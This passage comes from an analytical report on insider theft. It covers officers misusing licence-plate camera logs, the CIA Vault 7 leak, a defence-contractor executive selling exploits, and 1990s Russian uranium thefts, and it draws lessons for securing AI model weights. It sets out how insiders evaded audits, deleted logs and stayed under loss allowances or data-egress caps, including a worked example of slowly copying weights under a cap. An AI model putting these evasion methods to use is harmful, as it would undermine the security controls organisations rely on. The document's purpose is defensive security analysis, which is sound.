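None of the American officers in the table is known to have taken money, so their cases are betrayals of trust rather than corruption in the sense used here. Other cases are closer to the Russian trade. San Jose's police department fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser, according to *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, a list kept by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm. The entry mentions no payment.

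### Who reads the logs

Flock (2026) says its system is designed to detect misuse, deter it and hold users accountable. The logs have helped hold users accountable by giving prosecutors an exact count of searches in case after case. They have been much less effective at detecting misuse. The Institute for Justice found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it reviewed. Most came to light after victims complained.

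Klein's improper searches began in July 2024, and his department started investigating 25 months later, when the reporter called. Its earlier audits had reviewed the department's overall activity but never individual users. In Katy, Texas, police had no record of auditing an officer's searches before his ex-wife complained, about 11 months after the alleged misuse began, according to Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight*. The officer has pleaded not guilty.

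Reading every entry is impractical in a large city. Reason reports that users searched data from San Jose's cameras nearly 2.5 million times in six months. At one minute per search, checking them all would take about 40 people working full-time. Flock's audit tool first screens the entries automatically for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or searches by off-duty officers. NBC Palm Springs' *Kentucky Officer Accused of Misusing Flock Cameras 2,000 Times* (2026) reports that the tool flagged Zahir within months and that his alleged searches ran from January to May 2026. The tool would be less likely to flag five searches like those of Morales.

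Only about a quarter to a third of agencies had turned on the tool by August 2026, when Flock announced that it would make the tool compulsory. The company also said it would lock out flagged users during a review, according to FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails*.

The alerts still go to the officer's own department, which is a problem when the suspect runs it. Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his ex-girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her daughter roughly 600 times, according to logs the Post cites. Georgia's state investigators arrested him on stalking and other charges, but he died before trial. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Bakely asked. A search can also be logged under the wrong person's name. One of the Indianapolis officers allegedly used a colleague's credentials to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

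Logging did not stop any of these officers. According to the district attorney, Klein stopped his improper Flock searches in December 2025, when officers in Lufkin learned that the public could obtain their search histories. He kept misusing two other police databases until June 2026. This is only one man's behaviour, but it suggests that he feared the public seeing his searches more than he feared the logging itself.

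Also in December 2025, Flock began hiding most officers' names, the plates they searched and their reasons from public copies of the logs. Some secrecy may be justified, because a suspect could otherwise check whether police were following his car. But departments could give the full logs to an outside auditor, or release them after a delay, without warning suspects.

### What a case number adds

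Flock has long asked officers to give a reason for each search. In Joplin, Missouri, 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% were linked to a criminal case, according to an advocacy group that obtained the logs. Jalopnik's *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock* reports that officers elsewhere typed "LOL" or "Hehe", citing an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Flock began replacing the text box with a menu of offences in late 2025. The menu prevents joke entries, but it also makes false reasons look like real ones. Goodson allegedly gave reasons such as drug possession and road rage for searches of his wife's car, although she was never part of a criminal investigation.

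A case number is easier to check than a stated reason. A supervisor, or software connected to the department's files, can check whether the case exists, whether the officer is working on it and whether the plate is related to it. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that a required number would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a well-managed department. If nobody checks, an officer can enter the number of any open case.

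Flock plans to require a case code for police searches by the end of 2026. Officers will be able to skip the code in an emergency, and the system will flag those searches for review. The exception is reasonable, since an officer looking for a kidnapped child may not have a code yet. An officer using the system to stalk someone could also claim an emergency, but he would have to do so for every search, giving reviewers more searches to question.

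## Dangerous assets lost from state custody: CIA hacking tools, a contractor's exploits and Soviet uranium

The American officers who misused Flock's cameras looked people up one at a time but did not take the system itself. Insiders at the CIA, an American defence contractor and Russian nuclear sites took dangerous assets. The CIA and the contractor lost hacking tools, which, like model weights, can be copied without removing the original. The Russian sites lost uranium, which a stock count can reveal is missing.

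### A network with few controls

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes the loss as the largest data loss in the agency's history. An employee had copied the material in spring 2016, and the CIA did not notice until the announcement. The report was internal, but after prosecutors mentioned its findings in a criminal case, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Justice Department for it, according to The Washington Times (2020). He received a redacted, incomplete copy, according to a Washington Post story reprinted by IOL.

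The tools were on a development network called DevLAN, where users shared administrator passwords, so a login did not identify the person using it. Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. No effective control stopped people from copying files to removable drives. The network did not monitor what users did, and its servers had no robust audit logs.

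Without those records, the task force could say only that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, an almost 190-fold range. The CIA had to judge what WikiLeaks held partly from what it published. That material came from a source code store and the staff's shared notes, not from the "Gold" folder of finished tools, although the folder had newer versions that were easier to use. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. This gives some support to the idea behind egress limits, though nobody can separate the effect of the folder's size from that of its protection.

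The task force also acknowledged that the CIA might still not have known about the loss if the employee had given the data to a hostile state. It thought the same was true of most data on the agency's other operational systems.

### Why the builders neglected security

The centre built cyber weapons, for which demand was growing, and the task force found that it did so "at the expense of securing their own systems". But DevLAN had its security certification and met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA had secured its main office network early, but it let operational units run separate systems for speed and decide how far to police themselves. No single officer had the power to make every system secure, so nobody was accountable for security failures.

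A unit in this position has poor incentives to prevent theft. It gets credit for a tool as soon as an operation uses it, but none for preventing a theft. Stricter controls delay the unit's work, while a theft harms the whole agency, its allies and anyone whose computer the tools can attack. The harm may also come after the managers have moved on, and most of the centre's managers in 2017 had joined after the breach.

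Under the simple accounting used earlier for OpenAI, controls are worth having when *qL*, the expected saving from fewer thefts, is greater than *D*, the delay they cause. A unit that bears only a share *s* of the loss will want them only when *sqL* is greater than *D*. If the whole agency should accept up to 18 days of delay a year, as in the earlier example, a unit that bears a tenth of the loss would accept only 1.8 days. Reminding staff that security matters would not change this calculation. The agency would have to hold managers responsible for losses or let someone outside the unit decide which controls to adopt.

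The task force blamed "resource choices and cultural resistance" for the slow spread of monitoring. Lack of money is not a plausible explanation, since the CIA requested $14.7 billion for 2013, according to a budget that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. His leaks, and earlier ones to WikiLeaks, had also given the CIA ample warning. The centre's culture favoured creativity and collaboration, much like OpenAI's, and that probably helped people build good tools.

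### The trials of Joshua Schulte

Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the centre, had fallen out with a colleague and with the managers who handled the dispute. Prosecutors said he used his administrator rights in April 2016 to get back into a project that managers had removed him from. The CIA noticed and took administrator rights away from the developers, but Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open on one server. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his rights, copy the backups and delete hundreds of log files. Opexus made a similar mistake nine years later, when it dismissed the Akhter brothers and forgot to close Muneeb's account.

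The government also presented evidence that Schulte had put outside discs and thumb drives into his workstation and copied a months-old backup file, according to the account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. He later wiped two disk drives.

At Schulte's first trial, in 2020, his lawyers argued that DevLAN was so insecure that many other people could have taken the files. The jury convicted him of lying to the FBI and of contempt of court but could not agree on the theft charges. Ding's lawyers made a similar argument about Google's documents, with less success. In July 2022 a second jury convicted Schulte on all nine counts it considered, including illegally gathering and passing on defence information. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in February 2024, a term that also covered crimes involving images of child sexual abuse.

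### The executive who sold exploits

Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris, sells the US government and selected allies exploits, which are code that uses software flaws to break into phones or computers. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to run Trenchant while he was stealing from it. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets and admitted selling eight exploit components to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

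Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams was a "super user" of the network, able to see all its data, activity and logs, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* in Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter. He copied the code to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company, according to court documents described in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025).

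| Date | What Williams did | What investigators did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Signed his first contract, for about $240,000 | Nothing yet |
| December 2023 | Signed a contract worth $2 million | Nothing yet |
| October 2024 | Became general manager and oversaw the company's leak inquiry | The FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code |
| February 2025 | Told a developer in London that the company was suspending him | The FBI ran its own inquiry |
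| June 2025 | Signed a $500,000 contract and delivered the code | The FBI inquiry continued |
| 2 July 2025 | Explained to the FBI how an insider could remove code on a drive | Agents interviewed him as a volunteer |
| 6 August 2025 | Confessed | Agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts |

The company's inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had gone online from a device that was supposed to stay disconnected. Williams supervised the investigator, so a colleague who suspected Williams would have had to report it to him or bypass him. Trenchant dismissed the London developer, who says he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the browser exploits the company apparently thought he had stolen. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for what Williams had done. L3Harris could have avoided this by having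 people outside Trenchant run the inquiry and check everyone with access, including the general manager.

Williams signed his contracts as John Taylor. They provided for more than $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he collected about $1.3 million. The usual estimate of the company's loss, $35 million, came from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight components were worth about that much. Prosecutors wanted him to repay the full $35 million. The court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay, Zero Day later reported. None of these amounts includes the harm to people whose devices the buyers may have broken into.

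In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. His lawyer had argued that the products were not classified and that prosecutors couldn't show he knew they would reach the Russian government. But the broker, Operation Zero, publicly named that government as a customer. The US Treasury, quoted by MeriTalk, says Operation Zero sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams sold at least one more component after he recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written.

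Williams's theft was corruption in the sense used earlier, as was the sale of police camera data in Moscow, but low pay doesn't explain what he did. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing. He told the court that he had been depressed, burnt out and short of money, while prosecutors pointed to his spending on holidays, jewellery and a house. Nobody seems to have recruited him. He approached the broker himself, 17 months before it advertised payments of up to $20 million for some phone exploits.

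RAND's main defence at SL5 is a disconnected network, which did not stop the general manager from leaving with a drive in his bag. RAND's ban on storage devices in rooms with an isolated network would have made the theft harder, but enforcing it would still have required someone to search him.

### Uranium in a balcony jar

In May 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, began taking home uranium enriched to 90%, a level suitable for a bomb. He described how he did it in a 1996 interview for Frontline, an American documentary series. The interview's title, *Yuri Smirnov*, gives him a different first name.

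Smirnov weighed the uranium and kept the records himself. The plant allowed for losses of about 3%, because some material always spilled or stuck to equipment. By working carefully, he could lose less than that and keep the difference. Suppose a laboratory processes 35 kilograms a month and a careful worker loses 2% of it. The permitted loss is 1,050 grams and the real loss is 700, so he can take 350 grams a month and the books will still balance. In four and a half months he would have almost 1.6 kilograms, about as much as Smirnov took.

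He filled a small vial while his colleagues were out smoking, wiped it clean and put it in his pocket. CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* puts the number of thefts at 25 to 30. The plant had no radiation detectors at its exits and nobody searched bags. He kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony and stopped at 1,538 grams, partly because he had read in a newspaper about thieves who took 1,200. The plant's books never showed the loss, according to Frontline's *Podolsk, Russia*.

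Police caught him by accident in October 1992. He was at the station, on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer, when he met some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from a factory. Officers searched his bag too, and learned what was in it only because he told them. A court gave him three years' probation.

Smirnov had hoped to make about $500, two years' salary, to buy a refrigerator and a stove and repair his flat. Prices had begun rising much faster than wages that year, and he said he panicked. He said he had never taken anything from the plant before.

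### Two thefts from the navy

In July 1993 two sailors stole 1.8 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 36%, from the Andreeva Guba naval base in the Murmansk region. One of them was the guard on duty at the alarm post. The thieves cut an exposed alarm wire, forced a padlock and carried off two fuel rods, according to Frontline's *Andreeva Guba*. Investigators soon recovered the uranium, and a court sentenced the sailors to four and five years. They said two officers had helped them, but the court acquitted both for lack of proof.

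That November a naval officer walked out of a Murmansk shipyard with ten pounds (4.5 kilograms) of enriched uranium, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*. His brother, who worked at the yard, had told him it was poorly guarded. The officer hid the uranium in a garage while he looked for a buyer. Police arrested him after his younger brother asked a fellow officer to help sell it, according to Fox News. *Potatoes Were Guarded Better*, a 1995 article about the case by Oleg Bukharin and William Potter, takes its title from a remark by the naval investigator.

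Accounts of these thefts often conflict. A report by the environmental group Bellona (2002) describes what may be the shipyard theft but dates it to 1992 and puts the amount at 15 kilograms. Potter and Sokova (2002) reviewed a decade of trafficking cases and end their article by discussing how unreliable the data are.

### What pay and supervision had done

The Soviet Union protected nuclear material mainly by controlling the people who handled it. It paid them well, housed many in closed cities and had the KGB watch them, according to Frontline's *Loose Nukes* (1996). It did not carry out full inventories. A reactor building in the research town of Obninsk held almost eight tons of bomb-grade material, much of it in tens of thousands of pocket-sized disks. Staff had mostly accounted for it by weight, so a thief could have replaced a disk with ordinary metal. Gennady Pshakin, who coordinated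 safeguards there, said he and his colleagues had discussed attacks from outside but never theft by one of their own.

Smirnov could therefore have carried a vial out of the plant as easily in 1985 as in 1992. Inflation gave him a reason to steal, and the collapse of the Soviet state probably gave him less to fear. The plant had no detectors or searches to offset the greater risk of theft.

Conditions worsened in the 1998 financial crisis. *Loose nukes fears* (Bunn, 1998) collected reports of guards who left their posts to look for food, and of others who were reluctant to patrol because they had no winter uniforms. Some sites lost their alarms and cameras when the electricity company cut off their power over unpaid bills. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, American visitors saw an unguarded building that held 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, because the institute couldn't afford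 to pay a guard $200 a month. Many of these reports came from newspapers and conference papers, and some may be exaggerated. But they covered many sites, and several named Russian officials confirmed that wages had gone unpaid.

Russian prosecutors gave a more reassuring assessment in a review published by Frontline. They judged accounting and physical protection good enough overall, but admitted that thefts had happened and said that lack of money was slowing improvements. These admissions are more credible than the overall judgment because the prosecutors had reason to protect Russia's reputation.

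### What the American upgrades achieved

In the mid-1990s the United States began paying for locks, detectors and inventories at Russian sites. In Obninsk, Russian and American scientists first secured the reactor building and then started counting the disks, measuring each one's gamma rays to check that it contained enriched uranium. An exit detector would probably have caught Smirnov, and an inventory based on measurements would have made his bookkeeping trick much harder.

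Progress was slow. By late 1996 the work was complete in only one building at the Kurchatov Institute. Two years later Bunn reported that some sites had stopped using their new equipment because they couldn't afford to maintain it. By 2007 the US Energy Department counted 175 buildings as secured, but GAO found that some had received only limited upgrades. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014.

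There has been no publicly known theft of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from Russia since the 1990s. The upgrades probably helped, but Russia's economy also recovered after 1999 and nuclear workers were paid again. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because they happened together.

Smugglers have nevertheless continued to offer small samples. In 2011 a former policeman carried highly enriched uranium into Chisinau, the capital of Moldova, in a shopping bag. It was the third such case in more than a decade, and the uranium in all three appeared to come from the same Russian military site, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015). Somebody may have stolen a larger quantity in the 1990s, and dealers may have been selling it off ever since. An inventory begun after the theft couldn't rule this out, because it would count only the uranium that was left.

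Norway and Britain helped pay for roads and fences at Andreeva Bay in the far north, the site of the 1993 theft. But The Moscow Times (2019) reported that prosecutors still considered a single concrete fence at a nuclear waste facility in the region too weak to stop terrorists. A better fence would not have stopped the 1993 theft, because a guard committed it.

### Did decay cause the losses?

Decay can be blamed for a theft if it came first and disabled a control that would probably have worked. The Luch theft meets this test better than any AI case. Good pay and fear of the KGB were the main controls on insiders, and both had weakened. Smirnov had worked at Luch for more than 25 years, and he began stealing within months of the inflation that destroyed his pay. His explanation for the theft may be self-serving, but he gave it after his sentence, when he had little to gain, and his modest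 plans for the money support it.

No similar theft is known from before 1992, but this is weak evidence that such thefts were rarer in Soviet times. The state did no full inventories and censored its newspapers, so it could easily have missed or hidden one. Smirnov himself said articles like the one that inspired him had not appeared before.

The timing of later thefts doesn't fit a simple link between pay and theft either. Five of the six known thefts or attempted thefts of weapons-usable material from Russian sites between 1992 and 1998 happened in the first four years, a rate of 1.25 a year. The sixth was an attempt in the Chelyabinsk region in 1998, when wages were months late across the industry. The earlier rate would have produced about 3.75 cases in 1996–98. If that rate had held, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 11%, so the fall may be luck. It may also reflect the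 first security upgrades, or thieves who had learned that there were few real buyers.

Most of the decaying sites have no known thefts. Russia kept such material at roughly 50 sites, so six cases in seven years is a rate of less than 2% per site per year. Undetected thefts would raise that rate, perhaps several times over. Even so, decay seems to have made theft more likely but still unlikely at any one site in a given year.

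The American cases do not support decay as the cause. DevLAN never had the monitoring it needed, so neglect explains Schulte's theft better than decay does. Trenchant had a rich parent company and an isolated network, but a highly paid manager still sold its products. Poor institutions may lose dangerous assets more often than rich ones, but these two cases show that money and prestige aren't enough to prevent such losses.

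### Recurring mistakes

Bunn later wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) with the political scientist Scott Sagan. It draws ten lessons from thefts, attacks and sabotage at nuclear sites and elsewhere. Most warn against a comfortable assumption, and several closely fit the thefts from the CIA, Trenchant and Russia.

| Assumption that Bunn and Sagan warn against | What happened |
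|---|---|
| Serious insider problems happen only in other organisations | Staff in Obninsk never discussed theft by a colleague |
| Background checks solve the problem | Schulte had a clearance, and Williams had worked for an intelligence agency |
| Managers will read warning signs correctly | The CIA's medical, personnel and security offices did not combine what they knew |
| Insiders do not conspire | A guard and another sailor robbed Andreeva Guba together |
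| Staff follow security rules | Russian guards switched off alarms because false alarms annoyed them |
| Preventing theft is enough | The CIA centre had no plan for limiting the damage if its tools leaked |

Bunn and Sagan also warn that insiders know how an organisation's defences work. Smirnov knew how much uranium the plant expected to lose, and Williams could tell the FBI exactly how a thief would avoid setting off an alarm. An organisation can respond by keeping some checks, such as unannounced searches, secret even from senior staff.

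Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their guide is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of risk. It doesn't establish how often organisations make the same mistakes and lose nothing, or which of its ten lessons matters most. The lesson about insiders conspiring is probably the most important one for AI companies, because two-person authorization fails when both people are in on the theft.

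### What carries over to model weights

A site that measures its uranium accurately can discover a theft because the stolen material will be missing. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, as copying the CIA's tools did, so a company needs a complete record of who read or copied the file. It also needs to protect that record from the people it covers. Schulte deleted logs, and Williams could read everything his company's security staff might have used against him.

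Smirnov stole within permitted losses, much as an insider could slowly steal model weights under a cap on outgoing data. In each case the organisation allows some normal outflow, and the thief takes the part that legitimate work doesn't use. If a company caps outgoing data at 50 gigabytes a day but its products need only 30, an insider can take the other 20 and finish a 500-gigabyte copy in 25 days. The company can reduce this margin by measuring real traffic often and lowering the cap to match.

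Williams could sell each exploit as soon as he had copied it, and even Smirnov's first vial was worth something as a sample. But a model with a large part of its weights missing generally won't work, so a thief who copies weights slowly and has only 60% of the file when the company notices has little to sell. Late detection is therefore more useful for weights than for exploits, if it comes before the copy is complete.

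Finding a buyer may be harder too. Smirnov planned to look for one by wandering around Moscow and reading the names on office doors, and German police caught several would-be uranium dealers in 1994 by posing as customers. Williams could sell to a broker that published its prices and paid in cryptocurrency. No comparable public market for stolen weights is known. If one appeared, theft would become more attractive to employees who have access but no contacts, and companies should tighten their controls in response.

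None of these organisations discovered its loss through its own monitoring. The CIA learned of its loss from WikiLeaks after almost a year, and Trenchant learned from the FBI two and a half years after Williams's first sale. Luch found out through a chance arrest, and the shipyard thief was exposed when his brother asked the wrong person for help. A careful thief working for a patient intelligence service would have avoided these mistakes, so similar thefts may well have gone unnoticed.

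A company should therefore plan for a theft it fails to stop. When an exploit is stolen, its owner can warn the maker of the software it attacks. The NSA reportedly did this after losing a tool that used a flaw in Windows, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, many of them still unpatched. Nobody can patch stolen weights, but a developer can list in advance which attacks a model would make easier, whom it would warn and which software they should fix first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software companies early for a similar reason.
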